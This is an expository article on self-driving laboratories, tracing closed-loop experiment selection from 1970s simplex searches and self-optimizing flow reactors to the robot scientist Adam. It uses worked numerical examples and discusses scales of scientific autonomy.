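# Self-driving laboratories: closed-loop experimentation without a general planner

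## What a self-driving laboratory is and what it decides

In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm chooses experiments, robots carry them out, and the algorithm uses the results to choose the next experiments. Chemists use these laboratories to tune reactions, materials scientists to look for better films and catalysts, and biologists to test genes and drug candidates. The first such machines appeared in the 1970s. For most of the time since, narrow mathematical methods chose the experiments for problems that people had already set up. Since 2023, language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have taken over part or all of the planning in some laboratories.

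Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, divide a typical self-driving laboratory into automated instruments, an AI component that designs experiments, and orchestration software that schedules the equipment and manages the data. Together these run a closed loop, a repeated cycle of choosing, running, measuring and updating in which no person chooses the individual experiments. A campaign is one complete run of the loop toward one objective, with a fixed budget of experiments.

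### Two turns of the loop

Suppose a chemist wants more product from a reaction that takes place in a heated tube. *A Brief Introduction to Chemical Reaction Optimization* describes automated flow reactors of this kind, in which pumps push the starting materials through the tube. The flow rate sets the reaction time, since slower pumping keeps the mixture in the heat for longer. The chemist allows temperatures from 30 to 100 °C and times from 2 to 20 minutes. These two ranges make up the parameter space, the set of experiments the system may propose. The objective, the number the loop is meant to raise or lower, is the yield, which is the amount of product as a percentage of the maximum possible. The budget is 20 experiments.

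The system also needs a decision rule, a procedure that uses past results to choose the next experiment. A crude rule is to fit a plane to the results and move from the best point so far toward higher predicted yield. In an invented example, three starting experiments give yields of 40% (60 °C, 6 minutes), 48% (70 °C, 6 minutes) and 44% (60 °C, 8 minutes). In the fitted plane, yield rises by 8 percentage points for an extra 10 °C and by 4 points for an extra 2 minutes. The rule therefore raises the temperature by 10 °C but the time by only 1 minute, half of the 2-minute step, because the full step would add half as much yield as the extra 10 °C. The next experiment runs at 80 °C for 7 minutes, with a predicted yield of 58%.

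The software sets the heater and pumps (execution), and an instrument at the outlet reads a yield of 55% (measurement). The rule then discards the worst of the four results and refits the surface to the other three (update). On the new surface, a 10 °C change shifts the predicted yield by only 6 points, and a 2-minute change shifts it by only 2. The rule therefore chooses 90 °C and 7 minutes 40 seconds for the second turn. The predicted yield is just under 62%, but the measured yield is 52%.

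A chemist would suspect at this point that the heat has begun to destroy the product, but the rule does not account for that possibility. It discards the 44% result and refits the surface to the three remaining points. Because these lie almost on a straight line, the new surface predicts 30 more percentage points of yield for every extra minute, which would take the yield past 100% after two more minutes. Better rules avoid this error, and a good part of the history of self-driving laboratories consists of improving the rule while the rest of the loop stayed much the same.

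*Across‐the‐World Automated Optimization and Continuous‐Flow Synthesis of Pharmaceutical Agents* reports a campaign in which an operator in Los Angeles set three ranges: 30 to 70 °C, 5 to 20 minutes, and 0.5 to 1.6 equivalents of a reagent (its amount relative to the other starting material). The objective combined conversion, throughput and consumption of starting material. In three hours, the system ran nine trials and found conditions that gave an 86% yield: 41 °C, 10.9 minutes and 1.6 equivalents. Because 1.6 was the upper limit the operator had set, the system could not test whether a larger amount, such as 1.7, might have done better.

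The same structure holds for two variables or for twenty. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, write an experiment as a list of conditions *x*, drawn from an allowed space *X*, and the material's response as an unknown function *f*. The loop looks for the *x* in *X* that makes *f*(*x*) largest. It never sees *f* itself, only noisy readings

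*yᵢ* = *f*(*xᵢ*) + *εᵢ*,

where the error *εᵢ* covers the instrument, variation between samples and mistakes in automated analysis. Because of that error, a sensible rule will sometimes propose an experiment it has already run.

### Choosing experiments and working through a list

A laboratory can be automated without being self-driving. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces laboratory automation to the need to run large numbers of related experiments, particularly in pharmaceutical screening. In a high-throughput screen, someone lists the experiments beforehand, such as running the same biological test on every compound in a library, and the results don't affect what the robot does next. If the chemist above had written out a grid of eight temperatures and ten reaction times, the reactor would have run all 80 combinations whatever the first ten showed. Fox and Martens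 (2026), in *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, complain that people frequently conflate automation with autonomy. They distinguish a screening workcell, which runs a defined pipeline, from a self-driving laboratory, which chooses each successive experiment toward a goal its user has defined.

A fixed list of experiments works well while the space of possibilities is small, but quickly becomes impractical as the space grows. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a calculation for chemistry done by successive injections of reagents. Trying every possibility would take hours with one injection and up to 10⁴⁷ years with 32.

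Some systems fall between the fixed list and the closed loop. Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, call a system "piecewise" if a person carries the results to the algorithm and its proposals back to the bench, and "semi-closed-loop" if the two communicate directly but a person still has to take a measurement or reset the apparatus. *Perspectives for self-driving labs in synthetic biology* (2022) uses a stricter definition, which excludes any system that needs a person to finish the cycle.

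Repairing a self-driving laboratory can take human labour, which a fair account of the laboratory's costs would include, but repairs don't change what chooses the next experiment. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes inorganic materials from powders, a jammed rack or a spilled sample stops the robots. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes the graduate student who then gets an alert and logs in from bed to try to fix the problem.

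### Who decides what

*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately simple laboratory that shows the division of labour well. A robot mixes water with red, yellow and blue food colouring, a plate reader measures how much light the mixture absorbs, and the loop searches for a mixture that matches a target.

| Part of the loop | In the dye-mixing laboratory | Who decides |
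|---|---|---|
| Parameter space | Four volumes that add up to 250 µL | People |
| Objective | Smallest distance from the target absorbance at three wavelengths | People |
| Decision rule | Bayesian optimization in three campaigns, a language model in three | People pick the rule; the rule picks each mixture |
| Execution | A robot arm pipettes and mixes | People pick the equipment and write the procedure |
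| Measurement | A plate reader with three filters | People |
| Update | The new reading joins the record behind the next choice | Software, by a method people set up |
| Stopping rule | 48 mixtures, about four hours | People |

(Bayesian optimization is a search method that fits a probabilistic model to past results and uses its predictions and uncertainty to pick the next experiment.)

The machine chooses which points to test. This can be hard, and people often do it badly, but everything else, including the definition of success, comes from outside the loop. The three wavelengths in the dye experiment were used because the plate reader had filters for them. As Qin and colleagues acknowledge, two mixtures can absorb equally at those wavelengths and differ at others, so the loop could in principle reach a perfect score with the wrong colour, and it would have no way to detect the error.

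Errors in carrying out an experiment can also give the decision rule incorrect data. King gives the example of a robot instructed to dispense 100 µL that dispenses a different volume because of a blockage, evaporation or calibration drift. Unless a sensor detects the error, the decision rule receives a result paired with the wrong conditions and uses it like any other.

People decide which experiments a self-driving laboratory can propose when they define its search space, but descriptions of these systems tend to understate this role. *Automated navigation of condensate phase behavior with active machine learning*, for example, presents a platform that maps the conditions under which molecules in solution gather into droplets, and in which "humans are only tasked with defining the initial search space". Volk and Abolhasani recommend the better practice of reporting each variable with its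 minimum and maximum, so that readers can see what people had ruled in and out before the campaign began.

### Narrow objectives and restricted actions

A machine that acts repeatedly on the world to reach a goal, even one as narrow as producing a shade of green, has a kind of agency. This is called bounded agency when its objective, actions, resources or time are limited. The older laboratories lacked a general planner, meaning a system, today a language model, that can interpret a goal in words and devise steps in many domains. Chen and colleagues describe language-model systems that draft experiment plans, select tools, look up past results and coordinate several pieces of equipment, whereas a rule that takes in yields and returns a temperature and a time does none of these tasks.

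The action space is everything the system can cause to happen, including physical operations, code, purchases and messages. Restricting it is different from narrowing the objective, which limits what the system aims at. The action space is a broader concept than the parameter space, but the two nearly coincide in the flow reactor above, because the system can only set a heater and some pumps within their ranges.

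Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) draw similar distinctions for AI agents in general in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) summarizes their four dimensions as autonomy, efficacy (the ability to interact directly with the environment), goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is similar to the action space, and goal complexity is similar to the objective.

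Either the objective or the action space can be bounded without the other. A program given the yield objective still has a narrow objective if it can also order chemicals, rewrite the analysis code and send e-mail, but its action space is very large. The goal is open when a language model is asked to find out anything of interest about four liquids, but the action space is tiny if the model can only set four volumes.

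The dye experiment shows that a general planner does not by itself loosen either one. In three of the six campaigns, Qin and colleagues replaced the Bayesian optimizer with a language model, Claude Opus 5. It could run Python code in an isolated environment and propose the next mixture. It had no web search, and its instructions called the inputs and outputs *x* and *y*, without mentioning colour. Despite its broader knowledge, the model could choose only four volumes that added up to 250 µL.

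Self-driving laboratories usually choose from a small set of actions that people have defined, according to King, whose group built two of the best-known early systems, Adam and Eve. Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes, could choose among growth experiments of one type. Its successor Eve, which worked on early-stage drug discovery, could choose compounds and test conditions. Many later laboratories choose temperatures, concentrations or compositions within preset ranges.

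### King's scale of scientific autonomy

To say how much of the scientific work a machine does, King proposes six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No scientific autonomy | Performs calculations or searches on explicit request | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1: Task autonomy | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing data | Define the task, supply the inputs, interpret the result |
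| 2: Workflow autonomy | Links several tasks and may propose experiments | Select, approve and pass on information repeatedly |
| 3: Closed-loop autonomy | Selects and runs experiments, analyses results and updates a model, within a predefined question and experimental space | Specify the objective, available actions and operating boundaries |
| 4: Research-programme autonomy | Forms subsidiary questions and hypotheses and tests them within a broad domain | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
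| 5: Open-ended scientific autonomy | Identifies important problems and creates new concepts and methods | Do not intervene in the discovery process |

The laboratories that ran without a general planner belong at level 3. Adam comes closest to being an exception because it formed hypotheses, which the scale lists under level 4. But its hypotheses all concerned one kind of question about yeast, and people had chosen that question and the experiments Adam could use to study it. As for the top of the scale, Volk and Abolhasani wrote in 2024 that no platform had yet set its own scientific objectives.

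The same level number means different things on different scales, so it is of little use without the name of its scale. *Perspectives for self-driving labs in synthetic biology* also puts self-driving laboratories at level 3. Fox and Martens put the closed loop at level 4, because they use the lower levels for single instruments, then workcells, then laboratories that users operate remotely. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026), a scale for large shared research facilities, uses "self-driving laboratory" as a synonym for level 5, full autonomy, and cites the A-Lab as a demonstration of a loop that runs "entirely independent of human supervision". That is hard to reconcile with Sisson's description of the A-Lab, where people set the direction of inquiry and get up at night to deal with the robots.

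King's levels measure only human intervention. He wants separate reports on capability (how well the system performs), generality (the range of domains in which it works), scale, reliability, scientific significance and risk, because these can vary independently in practice. Important discoveries can come from level 3, and a system at level 5 can turn out results that are wrong or don't matter. A very capable system may also operate under close supervision for legal or safety reasons. On a single scale, readers could mistake a narrow machine's long unattended run for generality. The dye-mixing laboratory ran for 24 hours in total without anyone attending to it, but it could only match colours. A language model that answers questions about chemistry, law and medieval history on request has far more generality, but is at level 0.

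Assessing a system's level and its generality also takes different evidence. King would assign the level from observers' records of interventions, including who picked the problem, who supplied the key hypothesis and who sorted out the failures. Replacing a reagent bottle would count far less than supplying a decisive idea. Testing generality means moving the system to new instruments, materials or questions and seeing how much expert reprogramming it needs. Fox and Martens judge that today's autonomous platforms generalize poorly, since systems that excel at one objective seldom transfer to others without re-engineering.

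## Simplex searches and self-optimizing flow reactors

Computers were choosing experiments in chemistry laboratories about 25 years before the robot scientist Adam. Many of them used the simplex method, which compares the results of a few experiments, drops the conditions that gave the worst result, and tries a point on the opposite side of the remaining ones. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, so the method suited the small computers of the 1970s.

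### Moving a triangle uphill

A simplex is a figure with one more corner than there are variables, such as a triangle for two variables or a tetrahedron for three. In a simplex search, each corner represents an experiment. Spendley, Hext and Himsworth published a version with a fixed-size simplex in 1962, and in 1965 Nelder and Mead published one in which the simplex can stretch and shrink.

Suppose the chemist with the heated tube starts from three experiments: 60 °C and 5 minutes (40% yield), 80 °C and 5 minutes (55%), and 70 °C and 8 minutes (62%). The method drops the worst point, *W*, and takes the centroid, *P*, which is the average position of the other two: 75 °C and 6.5 minutes. It then reflects *W* through *P* to get the next experiment, *R*:

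*R* = *P* + (*P* − *W*) = (75, 6.5) + (15, 1.5) = (90, 8).

The yield at 90 °C and 8 minutes determines the simplex's next move. *Sequential Simplex Optimization* (Walters, Parker and colleagues, 1991) sets out the rules for reflecting, expanding and contracting. *Autonomous Optimization of Chemical Reactions in Flow* (Zahrt, 2019) adds a shrink step for when the other moves have not helped.

| Yield at (90, 8) | Move | What the laboratory does |
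|---|---|---|
| Above 62% | Expand | Tries (105, 9.5), further in the same direction, and keeps it if it gives at least 62%; otherwise keeps (90, 8) |
| 55 to 62% | Reflect | Keeps (90, 8) |
| 40 to 55% | Contract, far side | Tries (82.5, 7.25), halfway from the centroid to the new point |
| Below 40% | Contract, near side | Tries (67.5, 5.75), halfway from the centroid back to the worst point |
| Contraction brings no improvement | Shrink | Keeps the best point, (70, 8), and moves the other two halfway toward it, to (65, 6.5) and (75, 6.5) |

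A shrink requires two new experiments here, and more if there are more variables. The expansion would also take the heater past the chemist's limit of 100 °C, so a working laboratory needs another rule to keep experiments within such limits.

Suppose the new point gives 58%. The corners are now at 55, 58 and 62%, and the worst is (80, 5). The centroid of the other two is (80, 8), so the next experiment runs at 80 °C for 11 minutes. The search has turned from higher temperatures toward longer times without predicting any yields. The plane-fitting rule extended a slope until it predicted a yield above 100%. The simplex method can't do this because it uses only the order of the results, so yields of 4, 5.5 and 6.2% would have led to the same next experiment.

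### Computers at the bench before 1990

Chemical engineers had already closed a similar loop on larger equipment. *On-line Economic Optimization of a Chemical Reactor* (Bennett, 1971) describes an optimizing control system designed for a stirred tank and installed on a pilot-scale reactor. In analytical chemistry, Cram and Leitner described a computer that made real-time adjustments to a gas chromatograph, an instrument for separating mixtures. The computer scored each run by how cleanly the components separated.

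Two reports from 1978 describe systems closer to the modern self-driving laboratory. Winicov and co-workers described a synthesis system in which a computer ran reactions and adjusted their conditions based on the results. L. R. Parker's doctoral thesis at the University of Houston, *Computer-assisted optimization in analytical chemistry*, combined the simplex method with a home-built interface between a computer and laboratory instruments. Parker used it to improve the separation in a gas chromatograph within a time limit, and to make a calcium test more sensitive while keeping other performance measures within set bounds. The thesis includes the BASIC programs.

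Robots made the physical work more flexible. At Carnegie Mellon University, John Lindsey built automated synthesis workstations through the 1980s and 1990s. Anderson's *Slaves No More, `Smart' Robots Invade The Lab* reports that Lindsey had by then spent five years on a robot for the chemist's cycle of measuring, mixing, stirring and analysing. Lantrip's *The development of the Purdue automated synthesis system* describes a system with two robot arms, a reagent stockroom and a barcode station. According to a grant summary on Grantome, the planned menu of experimental designs let a chemist pick a fixed grid, a statistical screening design or a "self-directed" simplex, so the same hardware could work through a list or run a closed loop.

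In 1990 Jan Żytkow and colleagues used a program called FAHRENHEIT to run electrochemical experiments and look for regularities in the measurements. Żytkow had earlier worked on BACON, which searched numerical data for equations and could rediscover known scientific laws. King calls the 1990 work the first use of an AI system to control laboratory equipment directly, and considers it important because earlier discovery programs had worked mainly on existing data. It was the first only if the simplex programs of 1978 don't count as AI. Those programs searched for the best settings, whereas FAHRENHEIT searched for a general relationship.

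Closed-loop experimentation began about forty years before machine-learning models started to propose the experiments, but histories of the field often start much later. *Synergizing Chemical and AI Communities for Advancing Laboratories of the Future* places the emergence of self-driving laboratories in the late 2010s, which is a fair date for the arrival of the learning models.

### Why flow reactors suit the loop

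A simplex search usually proposes one experiment at a time. On a workstation with eight reactors, like the one in the Purdue plan, this leaves most of the reactors idle unless several searches run in parallel. It suits a flow reactor better, because a flow reactor runs its experiments one after another.

A flow reactor needs very little handling between experiments. A new experiment in a flask means weighing, filling, heating, sampling and cleaning. In a flow reactor, the computer changes a pump speed or a heater setting and waits until the new mixture has flushed out the old. The reactor is then at steady state, meaning the composition at the outlet no longer changes with time, so the exact moment of measurement doesn't matter. The reaction time is the reactor's volume divided by the flow rate, and the relative speeds of the pumps set the proportions of the reagents.

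*Automated Microreactor System for Reaction Development and Online Optimization of Chemical Processes* (McMullen, 2010), a doctoral thesis from Klavs Jensen's group at MIT, describes the engineering in detail. The reactor was an 87 µL channel etched into a silicon chip. For each experiment, the system brought the chip to the chosen temperature, flushed it with 600 µL of fresh mixture (about four times the volume of the chip and tubing), and sent a sample to a liquid chromatograph, which separates the components so that software can calculate the yield. The chip sat on a thermoelectric element that could heat or cool it, because the next experiment might need a higher or lower temperature and a liquid bath changes temperature slowly. McMullen first tried to measure the mixture with ultraviolet light, but gas bubbles lodged in the measuring cell and ruined the signal.

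Solids clog the narrow channels of flow reactors, and Zahrt adds that most laboratories did not have access to the equipment. Holmes (2017) wrote that the pharmaceutical industry was still not using self-optimizing flow reactors widely in process development.

### Nanoparticles to order

In *Intelligent routes to the controlled synthesis of nanoparticles*, Krishnadasan, Brown and colleagues (2007) used a flow reactor to make cadmium selenide particles a few nanometres across. These particles glow under a laser, and their colour depends on their size. Two pumps fed solutions of cadmium oxide and selenium into a heated Y-shaped chip, and a spectrometer recorded the light from the particles as they left. The user chose a target wavelength, and the software reduced each spectrum to one number, the "dissatisfaction coefficient". It searched for the pump rates and temperature that made this number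 smallest, which meant the brightest particles at the chosen wavelength.

The search used SNOBFIT (Stable Noisy Optimization by Branch and Fit), which Huyer and Neumaier had developed for expensive and unreliable measurements. It needs only a lower and an upper limit for each variable. After an initial spread of experiments, it proposes new ones in batches. One point in each batch comes from a quadratic surface fitted around the best result so far, others come from similar local fits elsewhere, and the rest are in little-explored regions. Krishnadasan and colleagues reserved 30% of the points for such regions, set the expected error in the data to 2%, and capped the search at 40 experiments for two variables and 100 for three.

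John de Mello, one of the system's designers, said in Nanowerk's *Push-button nanotechnology* (2007) that, to de Mello's knowledge, nothing quite like it had been tried for nanoparticles, and that everything the group was doing was still "quite simplistic". Both remarks seem right. The chemistry came from published recipes and the algorithm from applied mathematics, and the new part was connecting them.

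### Three reactions on the MIT reactor

McMullen's thesis is useful because it runs different searches on the same equipment. (Its simplex is a plainer one than Nelder and Mead's. It reflects until no reflection helps and then contracts, and it never expands.)

The first reaction was a condensation, with temperature limited to 40–100 °C and reaction time to 30–300 seconds. The objective combined yield with production rate, so it favoured short times. McMullen ran the simplex method, SNOBFIT and steepest descent, which estimates the local slope from a small grid of experiments and follows it. All three ended in the same corner of the allowed space, at or close to 100 °C and 30 seconds. Steepest descent needed the fewest experiments, because the response had no noticeable curvature to make the local slope misleading. SNOBFIT used 36, and the extra experiments gave some confidence that no better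 region lay elsewhere within the limits.

The Heck reaction was a more realistic problem. It uses a palladium catalyst to join a chlorine-bearing ring compound to an alkene, but the product readily reacts with a second molecule of the chloride. A surplus of alkene helps, though too much displaces the solvent. The system could vary the reaction time and the amount of alkene, up to 6 equivalents. The simplex method raised the yield from 41%, at 3 minutes and 1 equivalent, to 83%, at about 6 minutes and 5 equivalents. This took 19 experiments of roughly 20 minutes each, or a little over six hours, and used about 6 g of the chloride.

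In this campaign, when the simplex proposed more than 6 equivalents, the system ran the experiment at 6 and measured a yield of around 80%, but entered 0% into the algorithm. McMullen had added this penalty because points that pile up along a limit can flatten the triangle, after which the search can only move along a line. (In the condensation, the simplex did collapse onto the 30-second limit and finished by varying temperature alone.) The penalty worked, and the program lifted it once the triangle had contracted. The run needed no one in attendance, but setting it up took judgment about how the algorithm behaves.

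The same conditions also worked in a reactor 50 times larger, producing 26.9 g of purified product in just over two hours, a yield of 80%.

For the third reaction, which turns benzyl alcohol into benzaldehyde, the choice of variables mattered more than the search. Zahrt reports that the group's search over temperature and time alone raised the yield from 21% to 46%, while a search that also varied the concentrations of both reagents reached 80% after 46 experiments. The two-variable search worked as intended, but its results gave no sign of the better conditions outside its parameter space.

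### Where these searches fail

A simplex search climbs whatever slope it starts on, so if the yield has two peaks, the starting triangle largely determines which one it finds. The final result looks equally convincing either way. Running a second campaign from a different corner is a reasonable check, though it roughly doubles the number of experiments. SNOBFIT lowers the risk by using some of its experiments to explore unvisited regions, but it can still miss a narrow peak when the number of experiments is small. The Felpin group's *SmartCat* is a later version of the simplex, modified to escape local peaks and respect the limits on each variable.

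McMullen considers the simplex robust to measurement error because each move acts on the worst point instead of moving toward the best. Readings that are too high are the most dangerous. If the true yield at 70 °C and 8 minutes were 50% but an error made it 62%, the triangle would pivot around that corner and eventually shrink toward it. Walters and colleagues describe a safeguard called the *k* + 1 rule, where *k* is the number of variables. If a corner survives through *k* + 1 successive simplexes, the laboratory measures it again. Near a peak, error also hides the differences in yield that the method needs. In the Heck campaign, several conditions gave the same yield within experimental error, so the search could identify a good region but no single best point.

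Adding variables slows both simplex searches and steepest descent. With two variables, a simplex needs three experiments before it can make its first decision, and with ten it needs eleven. That is still manageable, but each later move replaces only one of the simplex's eleven corners. Steepest descent is slower still if it uses a full grid of high and low settings to find the slope, which would take 1,024 experiments for ten variables.

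For a chemist, the most serious limit of a simplex search is that it works only with numerical variables. The search uses the centroid of earlier conditions, which can be calculated for temperatures (70 °C for 60 °C and 80 °C) but not for solvents such as toluene and pyridine. Before the Heck campaign began, people screened solvents, palladium sources and ligands (molecules that bind to the metal and tune its behaviour) to find a combination that worked without clogging the chip. A later MIT thesis, *Automated feedback in flow for accelerated reaction screening*, argues that such choices tend to be the most challenging part of developing a reaction, which would mean that the machine had taken over the easier part.

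Later systems brought these choices into the loop. Zahrt describes a 2015 study by Reizman and Jensen with ten solvents and three continuous variables. The system ran 20 experiments at widely spaced conditions, 20 more in the most promising region and 27 to reduce the uncertainty about each solvent's best yield, then moved in the direction of increasing yield. It ran 93 reactions in total, compared with 19 for the Heck search. Reizman, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Suzuki–Miyaura cross-coupling optimization enabled by automated feedback*, searched over catalysts and ligands together with temperature, time and catalyst loading. Their method fitted response surfaces and eliminated the weaker catalysts as the results came in. Reviewing this work in 2019, Zahrt thought the optimization of continuous variables was nearly mature, but that the methods for discrete ones still had to improve before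 most chemists could use them.

Finally, a simplex search keeps only *k* + 1 results at a time and makes no use of those it has dropped. SNOBFIT and later Bayesian flow platforms such as RoboChem make better use of the results gathered within a campaign, but none of the early systems carried anything over from one campaign to the next. When Felpin's group used a modified simplex to optimize the four-step synthesis of the natural product carpanone, each step needed a separate search that started without information from the previous ones. The four searches took only 66 experiments in total and gave an overall yield of 67%.

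### Numbers and no chemistry

The software in the Heck campaign represented each experiment as two numbers and its outcome as one. It had no representation of palladium, bonds or solvents. McMullen had fixed the temperature at 90 °C because at higher temperatures palladium settled on the channel walls and the yield fell. If temperature had been a third variable, the simplex would have recorded lower yields and moved away from those conditions, but it could not have distinguished a fouled reactor from a poor set of conditions. Later experiments in the fouled channel would have looked worse too.

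This lack of knowledge also made the method portable, since a simplex works on almost any system with adjustable settings and a score. McMullen used a single program, Simplex.vi, for both the condensation and the benzaldehyde reaction, changing the variables, the objective and the step sizes. Parker had used the same family of rules on a gas chromatograph.

People had to interpret the results because the search could not. The best benzaldehyde conditions used only 0.65 equivalents of the chromium reagent for a yield of 80%. McMullen inferred from this that more than one chemical state of chromium was oxidizing the alcohol. The search also could not establish whether its results would hold in other equipment. When McMullen moved the condensation to a tube 60 times larger, the yields dropped well below those on the chip, probably because the larger reactor heated and mixed the liquid less evenly.

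The same reactor could also run a loop of another kind. For a reaction between isoprene and maleic anhydride, McMullen gave the software four candidate rate laws, equations for how the speed of the reaction depends on the concentrations. One of them allowed the reaction to run backwards. Each law *i* had a probability *pᵢ*, and the software measured its overall uncertainty by the entropy

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*,

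which is ln 4, about 1.39, when all four laws are equally likely and zero when one is certain. Using a method that Box and Hill had devised in the 1960s, the system chose the experiment with the largest expected change in *H*. In practice this means conditions under which the likeliest laws disagree clearly. It then updated the probabilities and chose again, until it settled on the law in which the rate is proportional to the concentration of each reactant. Here the closed loop was testing explanations instead of raising a yield, though a person had written out all four of them beforehand.

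## Adam: a robot that tested hypotheses about yeast genes

A few years before McMullen's experiments, Ross King's group at Aberystwyth University in Wales built what King called a robot scientist, a machine that drew up its own list of possible explanations and then tested them. The first version, described in 2004, rediscovered known facts about yeast genes with some manual help. Its fully robotic successor, Adam, followed in 2009 and looked for new ones. Both were used only to find which gene is responsible for which chemical reaction in baker's yeast.

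### Genes, enzymes and mutants

Yeast can live on a simple growth medium because it makes almost everything else it needs through long chains of chemical reactions. The small molecules in these chains are called metabolites. A protein called an enzyme speeds up each reaction, and a gene encodes, or carries the instructions for building, the enzyme. King, Young and colleagues (2005) reported in *The Robot Scientist Project* that yeast has about 6,000 genes and estimated that around 30% of them had no known function.

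Biologists keep collections of deletion mutants, yeast strains that each lack one gene. If the missing gene encodes an enzyme needed to make the amino acid tryptophan, the mutant cannot grow on the basic medium, although normal yeast (the wild type) can. Adding tryptophan restores growth. In the chain of reactions that makes tryptophan, adding a metabolite from after the missing enzyme's step also restores growth, but adding one from before it does not. The metabolites that restore growth therefore show roughly which step is blocked.

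Biochemists know that yeast carries out certain reactions and must therefore have enzymes for them, but they don't know which genes encode some of these enzymes. Adam's task in 2009 was to find the genes for these "orphan enzymes".

### From a map of metabolism to a growth curve

Adam's software stored yeast metabolism as a labelled hypergraph, a graph in which one link can join more than two points. This suits chemistry because a reaction often has several starting materials and several products. The points are metabolites, and the links are reactions labelled with their enzymes. King's group wrote the hypergraph in Prolog, a programming language based on logical facts and rules, so a program could draw conclusions from it. The main rule is that a cell grows if a path leads from the growth medium to every essential end product. Deleting a gene removes the links that depend on its enzyme.

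The software reasoned over this map in two directions. King and colleagues illustrate both with the rule "if a cell grows, then it can synthesise tryptophan". Deduction starts from the fact that a cell can't make tryptophan and concludes that it won't grow. Abduction starts from the observation that the cell doesn't grow and proposes that it can't make tryptophan. That would explain the observation, but it may be false, since the cell could be short of something else. If *T* is the map and *O* the observation, abduction looks for a hypothesis *H* such that

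*T* ∪ *H* ⊨ *O*,

which means that the map and the hypothesis together imply the observation.

Every hypothesis paired one gene with one enzyme. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in the program's notation: encodesORFtoEC('YBR166C', '1.1.1.25'). This means that the gene YBR166C encodes the enzyme numbered 1.1.1.25 in the standard classification. A robot cannot test this hypothesis directly, but it can test the software's deduction that adding the compound C00108 (anthranilate) would affect the growth of the strain without YBR166C.

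To run a test, Adam took strains from a freezer, grew them in plates of 96 small wells and measured how much light passed through each well. More yeast makes the liquid cloudier, so readings taken at least every half hour traced a growth curve. The software smoothed each curve and extracted features such as the delay before growth and the maximum growth rate.

In 2004 the robot had only needed to record growth or no growth. Biologists had already found most of the genes whose loss produces such a clear effect, so Adam had to detect small differences. A plate held the mutant and the wild type, each with and without the added metabolite, in 24 wells per combination. Adding a nutrient can change the growth of any yeast, so the hypothesis predicts that it will change the mutant's growth by a different amount:

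(*m*₊ − *m*₀) ≠ (*w*₊ − *w*₀),

where *m* and *w* stand for the growth of the mutant and the wild type, and the subscripts for medium with and without the metabolite. Adam trained a classifier to tell the two responses apart, then estimated how often it would do as well if the labels on the wells were random. If that was rare, the result counted in favour of the hypothesis. The result could then update the map of metabolism before the next cycle.

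### Rediscovering a known pathway

*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) used a well-understood part of metabolism, the pathway for the amino acids tryptophan, phenylalanine and tyrosine. King's group kept the map of reactions but removed the links between genes and enzymes, which the system had to recover.

Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* reports that the robot had eight mutants and nine metabolites, which it could add singly or in pairs, for 360 possible experiments. Running them all would have taken more than 180 days, and the group allowed five rounds, or ten days. The price of the chemicals also mattered, since on the group's relative scale anthranilate cost 10 and phosphoenolpyruvate cost 9,375.

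The decision rule aimed to eliminate all but one hypothesis at the lowest expected cost. Finding the best complete sequence of experiments amounts to finding the cheapest decision tree, a problem for which no efficient general method is known. Bryant, Muggleton and colleagues, in *Combining Inductive Logic Programming, Active Learning and Robotics*, derived an approximation that scores each candidate experiment *t* by

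*C*ₜ + *p*(*t*) · *c̄* · *J*(*H*₊) + (1 − *p*(*t*)) · *c̄* · *J*(*H*₋).

Here *C*ₜ is the price of the experiment and *p*(*t*) is the probability that the mutant grows. *H*₊ is the set of hypotheses that survive if it grows, *H*₋ is the set that survives if it does not, and *c̄* is the average price of the other experiments. *J* estimates how many more experiments it will take to single out one hypothesis from a set:

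*J*(*H*) = −Σ *p*(*h*) ⌊log₂ *p*(*h*)⌋.

The brackets mean rounding down, and the probabilities in each set are rescaled to add up to 1, so *J* is zero when one hypothesis is left. The probabilities came from how compactly each hypothesis summarized the results so far, with each extra bit of compression doubling a hypothesis's probability relative to its rivals.

Take a mutant that can't grow on the basic medium, and three hypotheses about its missing gene. In yeast, chorismate becomes prephenate, and the path then forks, with one branch leading through phenylpyruvate to phenylalanine and the other to tyrosine. Hypothesis A, with an invented probability of ½, places the missing enzyme at the start of the phenylalanine branch. Hypothesis B (¼) places it before the fork, and hypothesis C (¼) at the start of the tyrosine branch. Under B the mutant lacks both amino acids, so no single addition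 below can rescue it. With the prices from Aberystwyth's list, the scores are:

| Addition | Price | Mutant grows under | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthranilate | 10 | None of the three | 10 + 41.5 × 1.5 = 72.25 |
| Phenylpyruvate | 30 | A | 30 + ½ × 31.5 × 1 = 45.75 |
| Tyrosine | 53 | C | 53 + ¾ × 20 × 4/3 = 73 |

The rule picks phenylpyruvate, although anthranilate costs a third as much, because anthranilate belongs to the tryptophan branch and can't separate these hypotheses. If the mutant grows, A is the answer. If not, a test with tyrosine decides between B and C. The average bill is 30 + ½ × 53 = 56.5, against 66.5 for a system that always buys the cheapest experiment first. (The score of 45.75 is too low because *c̄* includes the useless anthranilate test among the likely next steps.)

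In the laboratory, using the rule cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. Much of the saving over random choice probably came from avoiding one chemical, phosphoenolpyruvate, which was in one in five of the possible additions and cost over 900 times as much as anthranilate. The saving over the cheapest-first strategy is better evidence that the rule chose informative experiments.

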